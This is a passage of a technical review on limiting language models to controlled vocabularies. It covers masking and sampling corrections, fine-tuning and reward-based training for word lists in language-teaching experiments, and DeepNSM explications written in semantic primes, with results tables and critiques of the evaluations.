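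Other methods start from masked text and correct it. One of them, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), cuts a masked answer at a random point, generates a new ending under the mask, and keeps one of the two versions based on their probabilities. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that repeating this brings the samples steadily closer to the true distribution.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) writes several drafts at once and weights each by its Z values. With 100 drafts about the pump, roughly 90 would start with A and 10 with B. After the next step, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and each B draft 0.9, so the totals are 0.9 and 9. The program then copies drafts in proportion to their weights, so about 91% of the new set start with B. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) notes that SMC runs well in parallel but uses more memory, while MCMC can converge quickly on structured tasks.

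Parys and colleagues compared these methods on 1,034 questions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to turn into database queries:

| Method | Samples per question | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| MCMC (10 steps) | 10.00 | 56.9% |
| SMC (10 drafts) | 10.00 | 56.7% |

Correcting the distortion gained four to five percentage points, and CARS did so with little extra computation. But the test was fairly easy for these methods, since about half of the model's unconstrained attempts already followed the grammar. A lexicon of a few hundred words would rule out nearly every ordinary answer of any length. Parys and colleagues acknowledge that CARS performs poorly when a model gives permitted text a negligible probability, and suggest that approximate methods may then be more practical.

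A faster option is to train a small program to estimate the correction. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and record which are valid. Their program then uses the current position in the grammar and the candidate token to predict the chance of a valid ending. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp, and came much closer to the true distribution than either. They tested it on database queries and short formulas. With a small lexicon, the 1,000 answers might include hardly any valid ones for the program to learn from.

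In the full proposal, SMC might also let a reasoner remove drafts that contradict the ontology before the model finishes them. Loula and colleagues use SMC in a similar way, to apply checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing partly written code.

### When masking cannot hurt the correct answer

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that a mask that permits the correct answer cannot lower that answer's probability. The proof assumes that the prompt, the model's reasoning and the expected format are the same with and without the mask.

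The proof follows from the masking formula. Let Y be the correct answer, with T tokens. Masking divides the probability of each token by the value of Z at that step, so

P_mask(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y)

The inequality holds because each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the mask blocks a token that had nonzero probability at any step of the correct answer, the probability of that answer increases.

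This is consistent with the pump example. The mask raised the probability of "There are bubbles in the pump" from 0.09 to 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, but it raised the probability of the permitted wrong answers from 0.009 to 0.9. The proof guarantees that the mask does not make a permitted correct answer less likely, but a wrong answer can still become far more likely.

The proof also applies to one exact answer, whereas people usually accept several wordings. If "cavitating" and "bubbles" both count as correct, the model gave a correct diagnosis at least 98% of the time without the mask and 10% of the time with it. The proof still holds because Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it is right in substance but in the wrong format. This makes sense when a program has to read the answer, but an operator would have understood "cavitating".

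If "bubbles" is not on the list either, the mask permits no correct diagnosis. The model will still write something, because masking always divides the full probability among the remaining words. Better sampling would not help, since the true conditional distribution also contains only permitted sentences.

Nguyen and colleagues note that developers can usually meet the last condition by fixing the format and allowing any text in the answer field. A small lexicon restricts that text, so every missing word may make some correct answers impossible. Coverage is therefore the central problem for the proposal. A rough synonym may not fully replace a missing word. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, models were less accurate when they had to use alternatives to the usual labels.

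Developers could include a sentence such as "The list has no word for this", but a mask will not make a model use it if the model gives it almost no probability. They could also record the value of Z, since Lipkin and colleagues point out that a very low value is a sign of a dead end. In the pump example, it would mean that the list had blocked almost everything the model was likely to generate. A system could send such answers to a person and use them to find missing words. This would be only a rough guide, because Z can also be low for harmless reasons, such as when the model gives most of its probability to a blocked synonym.

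The proof does not cover a mask on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues show that such a mask helps if it leaves only good lines of reasoning and hurts if it removes all the good ones. Most real masks would remove some good lines and some bad ones, so they could help or hurt.

### What a model loses without room to reason

Restricting a model to short answers can also limit which problems it can solve. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model that must answer from a finite set, such as "yes" and "no", without first writing out its reasoning. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that it always gives the same output for the same input.

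Earlier work had shown that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce one step of such a model, however long the input is. If the set of answers is finite, the longest has some fixed number of tokens, N. A stack of N of these circuits can reproduce the whole answer, and its depth is still fixed. The model can therefore solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using gates that count their inputs.

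Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is probably outside this class. For example, an operator might ask whether liquid can get from a tank to a drain through one-way pipes. A model that must immediately answer "yes" or "no" cannot solve every case unless TC⁰ equals NL, a class that contains it, and researchers widely believe that it does not. The result concerns networks of unlimited size, so it does not imply that a model would fail on any particular plant.

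The limit disappears when a model can write down each step of its working before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for any step-by-step computation that finishes in a reasonable time, some model can carry it out this way. The working in their construction uses only a finite set of symbols, which suggests that the loss comes from the limit on length and not from the small vocabulary. A controlled lexicon that allows answers of any length permits infinitely many texts, and the paper leaves open whether its negative result extends to such restrictions. But the positive result concerns a specially constructed model, and does not show that an ordinary one could reason well with a vocabulary of 2,000 words.

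Their practical method lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between markers around the formal parts of its output. This limits oversight because the word-list check does not apply to the reasoning, which is in unrestricted English.

### Combining masking with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning alone never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, because the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value. The fine-tuned models in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* all violated their word-list restrictions at least occasionally.

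If a fine-tuned model has an independent 0.1% chance of using an unlisted word at each word it writes, a 500-word answer has about a 39% chance of containing at least one violation, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. A correctly compiled mask would prevent all such violations.

Fine-tuning can nevertheless make masking work much better. A model that has learned the lexicon might start with "There are" because a sentence starting with "The pump is" often cannot be completed well with permitted words. Z would then stay close to 1, so the mask would rarely interfere and would distort the answer less. Exact sampling would also become practical. At the same 0.1% rate, about 61% of 500-word answers would pass without a mask, so rejection sampling would need fewer than two attempts on average.

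## Experiments in keeping a model to a word list

The most direct experiments on keeping a language model to a word list come from language teaching, where teachers already have lists of words that beginners know, and a conversation full of unknown words is little use to a learner. These lists grade words by difficulty, but they do not give each word a single defined meaning or connect it to an ontology. The experiments can therefore show how well a model keeps to a list and how well it writes when it does, but not whether a program could check its statements.

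### Example dialogues for schoolchildren

In *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, Yuan and colleagues trained models to practise English conversation with schoolchildren in China. They sorted the words in mainstream textbooks into four levels: L1 for the first four years of primary school, L2 for the last two, L3 for junior high school and L4 for senior high school. An L1 pupil knows only about 600 words. Tenses and plurals belong to the same level as the basic word, so a pupil who knows "apple" may also see "apples".

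The model plays a teacher called Anna, who responds to the pupil's last remark, adds something to it and asks a question. The researchers found no suitable collection of graded dialogues to train it on, so they made one:

1. They took topics from school textbooks and exams.
2. Two copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the teacher and the pupil. A mask limited both to the words for that level.
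3. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the dialogues without a mask. Its task was to correct errors while keeping the content and vocabulary the same.
4. A program checked every word against the list again, and people reviewed what was left.

The third step was necessary because the masked models made grammatical errors, misused words and repeated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 could have reintroduced unlisted words, so the program had to check its output. The finished training set has 6,420 turns of dialogue on 786 topics.

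Developers could use the same method for other word lists, since it produces fairly readable examples that keep to a list without anyone writing them by hand. However, the researchers chose topics that suited each level, whereas an assistant has to answer whatever people ask. For some questions, the permitted words may not allow a good answer, even if a second model corrects the grammar well.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 turns from each level.

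### Rewards for vocabulary and variety

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They started with a common method called GRPO, which samples several replies to the same message and compares each score with the group's average. Their scoring rule works like this:

- A reply scores 0 if it contains no question, more than two question marks, or anything that is not English.
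- Otherwise, it scores 0.2 if it has the wrong length or even one unlisted word.
- An acceptable L1 reply scores 0.8. At higher levels, an acceptable reply scores 0.5 plus 0.15 for each word that belongs to the pupil's own level, up to a limit.

The extra points at higher levels discourage the model from using only the easiest words. Even so, the model came to rely on one safe formula. When a pupil said they drank water with lunch, all eight sampled replies repeated this and then asked almost the same question, usually "Do you eat rice with your lunch?" The researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse.

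Their solution is Diversity Driven Policy Optimization, or DDPO. A simulated pupil keeps each conversation going for several turns, and the reward for a reply is a weighted sum:

R = λ_qual · R_qual + λ_sgl · R_sgl + λ_mul · R_mul

The first term, R_qual, covers quality. It combines the vocabulary rule with a score from a model that learned from 1,700 pairs of replies which people had compared. R_sgl penalises first replies that resemble the others in their group. This penalty stops falling once the overlap is below a set threshold, because a model that could always gain by being more different might end up writing gibberish. R_mul penalises later replies that reuse the tokens of the pupil's message or of the teacher's previous reply:

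R_mul = −(share of the reply's tokens also in the pupil's message + share also in the teacher's last reply)

The lunch conversation illustrates the effect, counting whole words instead of tokens. The formulaic reply has nine different words. Four of them occur in the pupil's message and seven in the teacher's previous question, so R_mul is −(4/9 + 7/9) ≈ −1.22. A model trained with DDPO replied that vegetables make food taste nice and asked what kind of food the pupil liked. That reply has 13 different words. None of them occur in the pupil's message and two occur in the teacher's question, so R_mul is −2/13 ≈ −0.15.

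### Violations and quality

The researchers compared the methods on a separate test set. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the replies from 1 to 5 on four criteria: relevance, task completion, richness of content, and how well they guided the pupil to say more.

| Model and method | Violation rate | Diversity | Richness | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.69% | 0.66 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
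| Prompting | 45.43% | 0.64 | 3.70 | 4.15 |
| Masking | 9.36% | 0.65 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.18% | 0.76 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| DDPO | 9.36% | 0.72 | 3.64 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.26% | 0.72 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.90% | 0.74 | 3.48 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, vocabulary reward only | 2.57% | 0.39 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| DDPO | 6.79% | 0.72 | 3.79 | 4.34 |

When the researchers put the whole list of permitted words into the model's instructions, the violation rate was slightly higher than without the list. Supervised fine-tuning roughly halved violations for Qwen and reduced them by more for Llama, but about one in five answers still broke the rule.

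DDPO had the same violation rate as masking on Qwen and a higher quality score. Most of the improvement over the base model came from the scores for completing the task (3.21 to 3.63) and guiding the pupil (4.50 to 4.87), which largely measure whether the reply adds to the pupil's remark and asks a good question. Richness rose only slightly for Qwen and fell for Llama. DDPO therefore made the models better at playing a teacher while keeping them closer to the list. The researchers did not train another model in the same way without the vocabulary rule, so the results do not show whether or how much the list itself reduced quality.

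The Llama tests also show a tradeoff between the rewards. With the vocabulary reward alone, GRPO had the fewest violations in the table and the worst quality. Adding the score based on human preferences raised quality to 4.33, almost as high as DDPO's, but violations rose to 13.81%. DDPO, which also used the diversity rewards, halved that rate and gave more varied replies. Giving the vocabulary reward more weight could presumably reduce violations further, but the writing would be somewhat worse.

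The effect of masking on quality is less clear than the researchers suggest. They write that it "severely hampers" quality, but Qwen's average fell only from 4.06 to 4.00. None of the four criteria covers grammar, which the researchers say masking damaged. Stronger evidence of harm is that they needed a second model to repair masked text before they could train on it.

### What counts as a violation

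The violation rate of 9.36% appears to be the share of replies with at least one unlisted word, not the share of all words that were unlisted. The researchers say their chart of the rate shows the proportion of dialogues with such words, and their scoring program flags a whole reply for one mistake.

The rate therefore depends on length. Acceptable replies had 10 to 15 words at L1 and 20 to 30 at L3 and L4. This may be one reason why the untrained Llama model broke the rule most often at L4 (64.3%), even though the list was longest there. If a typical reply has 20 words and mistakes are independent, a rate of 9.36% means about one unlisted word in 200. A 500-word answer would then have about a 91% chance of containing an unlisted word. The rate is low enough for short exchanges with a child, but a supervisor who wanted every word of a long answer to be on the list would still need a check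 afterwards.

The program also ignores names of people and places, numbers, spoken fillers, and unlisted words that have already come up in the conversation. The last exemption is sensible when a pupil mentions a dinosaur and the teacher wants to ask about it. For oversight it would be a loophole, because a model that had used an undefined term once could keep using it without further violations.

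It is odd that masking left any violations. The researchers say the mask disrupted the model's probabilities, causing grammatical mistakes and unexpected vocabulary errors, but this doesn't explain how an unlisted word got past the mask. The mask may have allowed word pieces that joined into unlisted words, or the mask and the checking program may have permitted different forms of a word. The researchers acknowledge that their lists can treat legitimate compounds, and words with prefixes or suffixes, as unknown, so some violations may be the checker's mistakes.

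### Whether to trust a model's ratings

The researchers compared GPT-5.1's quality ratings of 100 samples with those of four people with graduate-level English. GPT-5.1 ranked four commercial models in the same order as the people did, but scored each 0.26 to 0.40 lower. A difference of 0.24, as between Qwen's base and DDPO versions, may well be real. The 0.06 difference between the base model and masking is too small to mean much. The commercial models wrote without a restricted vocabulary, so the test does not establish whether GPT-5.1 detects the kind of damage that such a restriction causes.

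Some published replies suggest it might not. One DDPO reply about lunch begins "Water makes eating very nice!" Another, at L3, asks a pupil, "How does feeling proud make overcoming challenges feel more successful to you?" Both keep to the list and would probably score well for asking an open question, but a teacher would be unlikely to say either. The researchers also used a simulated pupil and did not test whether real children understood the replies or learned from them.

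### Checking first, then rewriting

A developer can also let a model write freely and correct the vocabulary afterwards. Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025) used this approach in *SRS-Stories* to write stories for language learners. Each story should contain only words the learner knows, plus ten new ones to learn from context. The model writes a first draft of 500 to 750 words, and a program lists the words the learner does not know. The model then rewrites the story with simpler alternatives. This happens five times, since further rounds did little.

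They compared this with constrained beam search, an older method that develops several versions of a text at once and forces in the new words. They combined it with a mask against unknown words. These are the results for intermediate English, with a model judge scoring grammar, coherence and interest out of 5:

| Method | Grammar | Coherence | Interest | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search with masking | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 6.71% |
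| Simple prompting, then rewriting | 4.05 | 4.22 | 4.01 | 0.64% |

The last column here does give a share of words, so 0.64% means one unknown word in 156, or about four in a story of nearly 600 words. That is similar to the rough estimate of one in 200 for DDPO, even though 0.64% looks much lower than 9.36%.

Kamzela and colleagues also asked fluent second-language readers to rate 50 English stories from each method. The readers gave the rewritten stories 4.08 for grammar and the beam-search stories 3.56. Coherence scores were about equal (3.92 and 3.96), and the readers found the beam-search stories slightly more interesting, but the difference was not significant. The readers therefore agreed with the model judge on grammar but not on coherence or interest. Across individual English stories, the judge's grammar scores correlated with the readers' scores at 0.56. In Polish, the correlation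 was only 0.21.

The comparison is weak evidence about masking alone, because beam search also had to force ten random words into each story. It sometimes listed these words out of context, and having to fit them in could account for some of the bad grammar. The experiment also included no stories without a vocabulary limit, so it cannot show how much the limit reduced fluency.

Rewriting worked best when the program gave the model a list of unknown words to replace. When the model first had to suggest synonyms, 5.03% of words were still unknown, perhaps because many of the synonyms were not on the learner's list either. Averaged over three levels of English, the method left 0.52% of words unknown with Llama 3.1 70B but 5.52% with a DeepSeek model of the same size.

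Replacing words one at a time can also damage the surrounding sentence. In one published story, a woman's family is "initially uncertain to support her idea". "Reluctant" would have fitted, and it was one of the words the story was supposed to teach, but it never appears. The model may have replaced it during a rewrite.

A program can discard bad drafts as the model writes, instead of repairing the finished text. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) did this with sequential Monte Carlo in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*. They asked a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to use particular grammatical patterns, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". With four drafts, the model used the right pattern 95% of the time. When the program also penalised any draft with a word outside a list of about 3,400 forms,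 the rate fell to 85%, but using eight drafts raised it to 94%.

The vocabulary limit made the other task harder, but extra computation made up for nearly all the loss. The replies were short, however, and 3,400 forms are enough for most everyday subjects. With a much smaller list, all the drafts might fail.

### Keeping the meaning

A teacher can change the subject if the right words are missing, but an assistant usually has to convey particular information. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) gave models a task closer to the assistant's, rewriting Wikipedia passages for language learners without leaving anything out. They measured the share of content words at or below the learner's level, ignoring names and common words such as "the". For A1, the lowest level of English, the share was 20.2% in the original passages and still only 45.1% after GPT-5.2, in its non-reasoning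 mode, rewrote them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

Prompting can look more successful when the target is looser. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) gave GPT-4o a reading level and some suitable words to include in Arabic essays. Another model predicted the essays' levels from the texts, and its predictions agreed almost perfectly with the intended levels. But GPT-4o could also use any other words, and an essay can have the right average difficulty while containing many unlisted words.

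Jeong and colleagues then trained a small model with GRPO, using separate rewards for vocabulary, meaning and coherence. To score meaning, a program matched each original sentence with up to four simpler ones, and another model judged whether the original and its matches implied each other. At the two easiest levels of English, training raised the share of suitable content words from 50.4% to 66.9%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.2. A third of the content words were still too hard.

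The researchers also removed the rewards one at a time. The figures below are averages over English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese:

| Rewards | Suitable words | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2% | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three | 76.0% | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No reward for meaning | 84.0% | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No reward for coherence | 88.6% | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the reward for meaning, the model used more suitable words and wrote just as coherently, but it lost much of the original content. This is a serious risk for the wider proposal, because a reader who saw only the simplified text would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Yuan and colleagues did not reward or measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether DDPO would have the same effect on factual answers.

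The meaning score is only a rough guide, because the researchers tested the model with the same measure they used to train it. In one published A1 rewrite, an astronaut who died in the Challenger disaster is said to have died in the Challenger "problem", and her work as an electrical, software and biomedical engineer becomes work in "electricity, software, medicine". The list had words for roughly the right subject, but the rewrite lost the seriousness of the event and the fact that she was an engineer.

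### Taboo with forbidden words

Another way to test whether meaning survives is to see if a reader can recover it. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain related words, and the others guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play with 194 Italian cards. Unlike a controlled lexicon, each card forbids a few words and permits all the rest.

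The experiments used two kinds of masking. The first banned, from the start, any token that might begin a forbidden word or a related word. For one card of forbidden words, this blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions, because a forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the". The second let the model complete a forbidden word, then went back and blocked it.

Another experiment changed one model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separates these into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The program found the feature most strongly linked to each forbidden word and pushed the activations away from it, without telling the model which words to avoid.

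The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules. A description failed if it used a forbidden word, a related form or the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Masking after each word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
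| Changing activations | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Prompting worked much better here than it did with the school word lists, and reasoning before the answer helped further. A model can probably avoid five forbidden words more easily than it can keep to hundreds of permitted ones. Nearly all the failures under masking came from using the target word, which the researchers had neither masked nor told the models to avoid. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of masked descriptions, compared with 3.1% of prompted ones. Masking blocked the most natural related words, so the model apparently used another obvious word that was still available.

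People then tried to guess the targets, and were right for 38.10% of the descriptions produced by masking, 31.03% of those produced by changing activations and 23.44% of those produced by prompting. Candussio and colleagues suggest that masking pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, whereas a model that has only been told to avoid words becomes too cautious. The differences could also be due to chance, because the percentages correspond to only about 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. If the guessers also saw descriptions that gave away the target, this would have favoured masking.

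The two models used as guessers gave conflicting results on whether masked or prompted descriptions made the target easier to guess. When gpt-oss-20b wrote the descriptions without reasoning, Gemma's ten likeliest guesses included the target 24.7% of the time for masked descriptions and 18.6% for prompted ones. With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, the rates were 2.1% for masked descriptions and 3.6% for prompted ones.

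All the methods produced much worse clues than people did. Human guessers got 85% of the targets from other people's carefully written clues. Some of the models' descriptions were fluent but unrelated to the target. One masked description of semolina was about a small, salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. Nearly half of the descriptions written with changed activations drifted into English, French or Spanish, which a list of forbidden Italian words does not prevent. A controlled lexicon would block the foreign words, but a model could still use permitted words to describe the wrong thing.

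### Fluency and the remaining gaps

Judging by these experiments, a trained model can probably write fairly fluently within a few hundred or a few thousand words, at least in short conversations on suitable topics. One study did not score grammar and another made the masked model include extra words, which weakens the evidence against masking an untrained model. Training with rewards is the most promising method so far, if the rewards also cover meaning and variety. Only Yuan and colleagues compared prompting, masking, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same task, and they left out rewriting. No study trained a model with DDPO and then had a program return any remaining unlisted words for correction, although this is the most obvious combination of methods.

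Most of the models were also fairly small, and those that the studies trained had at most eight billion parameters. Larger models might paraphrase better and follow a long list more reliably. A useful next experiment would give a strong current model a fixed lexicon and a set of questions not chosen to suit it. People could then compare the model's answers with unrestricted ones for grammar, completeness and how well they understood them.

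Such an experiment should also test whether the model uses words in the right sense. The checkers in all these studies compare only word forms, so they would miss a listed word used with the wrong meaning.

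## Experiments in paraphrasing with semantic primes

School word lists contain hundreds or thousands of words, but proponents of Natural Semantic Metalanguage hold that its 65 primes are enough to define every other word. If language models can write good explications, which are definitions built from these primes, developers could use them to define the general words in a controlled lexicon, and perhaps to answer questions in very simple terms. So far, researchers have mostly tested definitions of single words. In the main study, Baartmans and colleagues fine-tuned two models, both called DeepNSM, to write explications.

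### Building DeepNSM

Linguists write explications by hand. They draft a paraphrase, put it in place of the word in example sentences, see what has been lost and revise it. One explication can take weeks or months. There are too few published ones to train a model on, and many have licences that rule out an open dataset, so Baartmans and colleagues made their own:

1. They took 88,078 word senses from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and left out the primes.
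2. Several small open models wrote sentences using each word, so that every entry had between two and five examples.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote over 440,000 candidate explications, or about five for each sense.
4. A program scored the candidates out of 100 and discarded those below 35. Fewer than 15% passed, and most scored between 10 and 20.
5. The researchers kept at most two explications for each sense. This left about 44,000 entries, of which they used 43,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

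The DeepNSM models are versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on this data. The test used 149 hand-picked words, including nouns and verbs of thinking and speaking. Neither these words nor their synonyms were in the training set. The test compared DeepNSM with general models, which received instructions and three explications by experts as examples.

### Scoring an explication

The program in the fourth step combines two scores. The legality score measures how closely an explication keeps to the primes:

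Legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

A molecule here is any word that is neither a prime nor on a standard list of function words. Take this made-up line for "rough":

> When someone touches this thing with a hand, this someone feels many small hard things on it at this time.

Thirteen of its 20 words are primes, two ("hand" and "hard") are molecules, and five ("with", "a", "on", "it" and "at") are function words. Its score is 10 × (13 − 2) / 20 = 5.5. Scores range from −10 for a text made only of molecules to 10 for one made only of primes.

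The formula treats all molecules alike, so it penalizes "hand" as much as "theobromine". It also counts words regardless of their sense. Baartmans and colleagues point out that "above" is a prime in "the sky is above the ground" but not in "I am above this work".

The second score is for accuracy. The researchers hide the target word in a passage that would make sense with several different words. Another model, the grader, gives the probability of the hidden word, first from the passage alone and then with the explication as well. The score has three parts, all of them changes in the logarithm of that probability:

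Substitutability = gain from adding the explication − change when the explication loses lines + change when the passage loses sentences

The middle part rewards explications without padding. If removing the last two lines, one at a time, makes the word harder to guess, those lines were useful. The last part penalises gaps in the explication. If the word becomes harder to guess without the surrounding sentences, those sentences were supplying something the explication had left out.

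Suppose the explication raises the probability of "rough" from 0.001 to 0.1. The gain is ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 4.6. If removing each line halves the probability, the log probability changes by about −0.7 on average, and if removing each sentence lowers the probability by a fifth, it changes by about −0.2. The score subtracts the first average from the gain and adds the second, which gives 4.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 5.1. The researchers ran this calculation with three grader models and four passages for each word, and capped each result at 40.

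The overall score is twice the sum of legality and substitutability, which gives a maximum of 100. An explication that contains the word it explains is circular and scores 0.

### How the models compared

These are the averages for the 149 test words:

| Source of explication | Primes | Molecules | Legality | Substitutability | Circular | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | 8.0% | 55.1% | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% | 13.4 |
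| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 33.2% | −0.4 | 6.82 | 45.6% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 20.9% | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 11.5% | 5.1 | 6.40 | 2.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 13.8% | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% | 22.9 |
| DeepNSM-1B, unfiltered data | 61.1% | 10.9% | 5.0 | 5.22 | 4.7% | 19.7 |
| DeepNSM-8B, unfiltered data | 60.0% | 11.5% | 4.9 | 6.40 | 1.3% | 22.2 |
| DeepNSM-1B | 61.9% | 10.6% | 5.1 | 7.02 | 5.4% | 23.2 |
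| DeepNSM-8B | 63.9% | 10.4% | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% | 24.6 |

Fine-tuning taught the small models to use primes. The smaller Llama went from 29.2% primes to 61.9%, and it stopped putting the target word into nearly half of its explications.

DeepNSM-8B's lead over GPT-4o is much smaller, at 1.7 points out of 100, and comes mostly from keeping to the primes. Its better legality score added 1.6 points and its better substitutability 0.8, but it lost some of this because its paraphrases were circular more often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, and a current model might well do better than DeepNSM with instructions alone.

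Dictionary definitions have the highest substitutability score. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because the definitions and the untrained Llama models use few primes and often repeat the target word. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B was circular less often than DeepNSM-8B and still scored higher. Even if every circular dictionary definition had received the maximum of 40, the others would have averaged about 9, higher than any model's score. The test may favour dictionary definitions for another reason, since most have only one line and removing it leaves nothing. Still, it seems likely that ordinary words identify a meaning better than primes do, and that giving them up loses some accuracy.

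### Training and grading with the same score

The researchers used the same score to select DeepNSM's training examples and to evaluate its results. To measure the effect of this filtering, they trained a second pair of models on a random sample of the same size with no minimum score. The unfiltered 8B model scored 22.2, the same as Gemini, which had generated its training examples, and slightly less than GPT-4o. Filtering raised this to 24.6. DeepNSM-8B's entire lead over GPT-4o therefore depends on selecting training examples with the score used for evaluation.

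The improvement may still be real, since filtering increased substitutability by 15% for the 8B model and 34% for the 1B model, and neither was trained on the test words. But the models could also have learned to write in a way that suits these particular graders, one of which was Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for DeepNSM-8B.

As a more independent check, the researchers ranked the explications without knowing which model had written each one. DeepNSM-8B came first 33% of the time, GPT-4o 28%, Gemini 21%, DeepNSM-1B 13% and the two untrained Llama models 5% between them. If the ranking covered all 149 words, DeepNSM-8B came first for about 49 and GPT-4o for about 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a combined 46% for the two DeepNSM models, but this compares a pair of models with single ones.

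Baartmans and colleagues conclude that their scores agree with human judgement. The 1B model only partly supports this, since it scored higher overall than GPT-4o but human judges ranked it first less than half as often. They note that it often came second to its larger version.

The explications of "rough" show that a score can miss a mistake. DeepNSM-1B wrote that rough things do not have small things on the outside, which is the opposite of the truth, but the error does not lower the legality score because "not" is a prime. GPT-4o used the molecules "contact" and "points", and its version read more like an explication of "pointy". Gemini added confusing details about what was above or below the part being touched. The researchers judged DeepNSM-8B's version the best.

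It also did best on "elbow", using the molecules "arm", "middle" and "bend", while the 1B model's paraphrase placed the elbow where the hand touches the body. They preferred Gemini's paraphrase of "hypothesis". The paraphrases from GPT-4o and DeepNSM-8B included that people do something to find out whether an idea is true, but left out that the answer depends on what happens then.

DeepNSM has learned to prefer primes but is not restricted to them. About one word in ten in its explications is a molecule, which can be any English word. The researchers did not try masking all tokens except those for primes, or enforcing the theory's rules on how primes combine. A mask that allowed only primes would have blocked "arm" in the explication of "elbow", so a practical version would probably need a list of approved molecules, each with its own explication.

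### Translating there and back

Proponents also expect explications to survive translation better than ordinary definitions. Baartmans and colleagues tested this by translating each text into another language and back into English with Google Translate. They chose five languages for which translation software has little data, so that weaknesses would be easier to see. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much the returned text overlaps with the original in short runs of words.

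| Language | WordNet definitions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepNSM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur | 22.9 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 37.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 35.1 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| Dzongkha | 19.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Dinka | 24.4 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| Abkhaz | 26.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 33.2 |

When translated into another language and back, the explications scored higher than the dictionary definitions, by more than 20 points in Kinyarwanda. The primes may not be the reason, because the untrained Llama model used far fewer of them than GPT-4o and still scored higher than it in three of the five languages. Short, repetitive sentences may be easy to translate even if their words are not universal.

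The test also compares only the two English texts. If the software mistranslated a phrase in the same way in both directions, the original English would be restored, and only a speaker of Alur or Dinka would notice the error. An inaccurate text can also score well. DeepNSM-1B, which explained "rough" incorrectly, had the best BLEU scores of any model in Kinyarwanda and Dinka.

### The dispute over universal primes

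Linguists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether the primes exist in every language and whether they are enough to define everything else. One difficulty for the theory is that the list keeps changing. Wierzbicka's first set, in 1972, had as few as 13 primes. By 1989 there were 28, and in August 2014 the addition of "don't want" brought the total to 65. Some of the additions, such as "happen", were words that linguists had previously defined using other primes. If a definition of "happen" once seemed satisfactory, some of the present primes may be definable too.

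Wierzbicka answers, in a 1989 paper listed in NSM Approach's *What is NSM?* (2017), that nobody can find the right set of primes by theorising. She says linguists have to work by trial and error, using large numbers of words, and should expect to revise the list. This is a fair defence of the research, but a developer building a lexicon on the primes would still have to choose one version of the list and accept that linguists might later change it.

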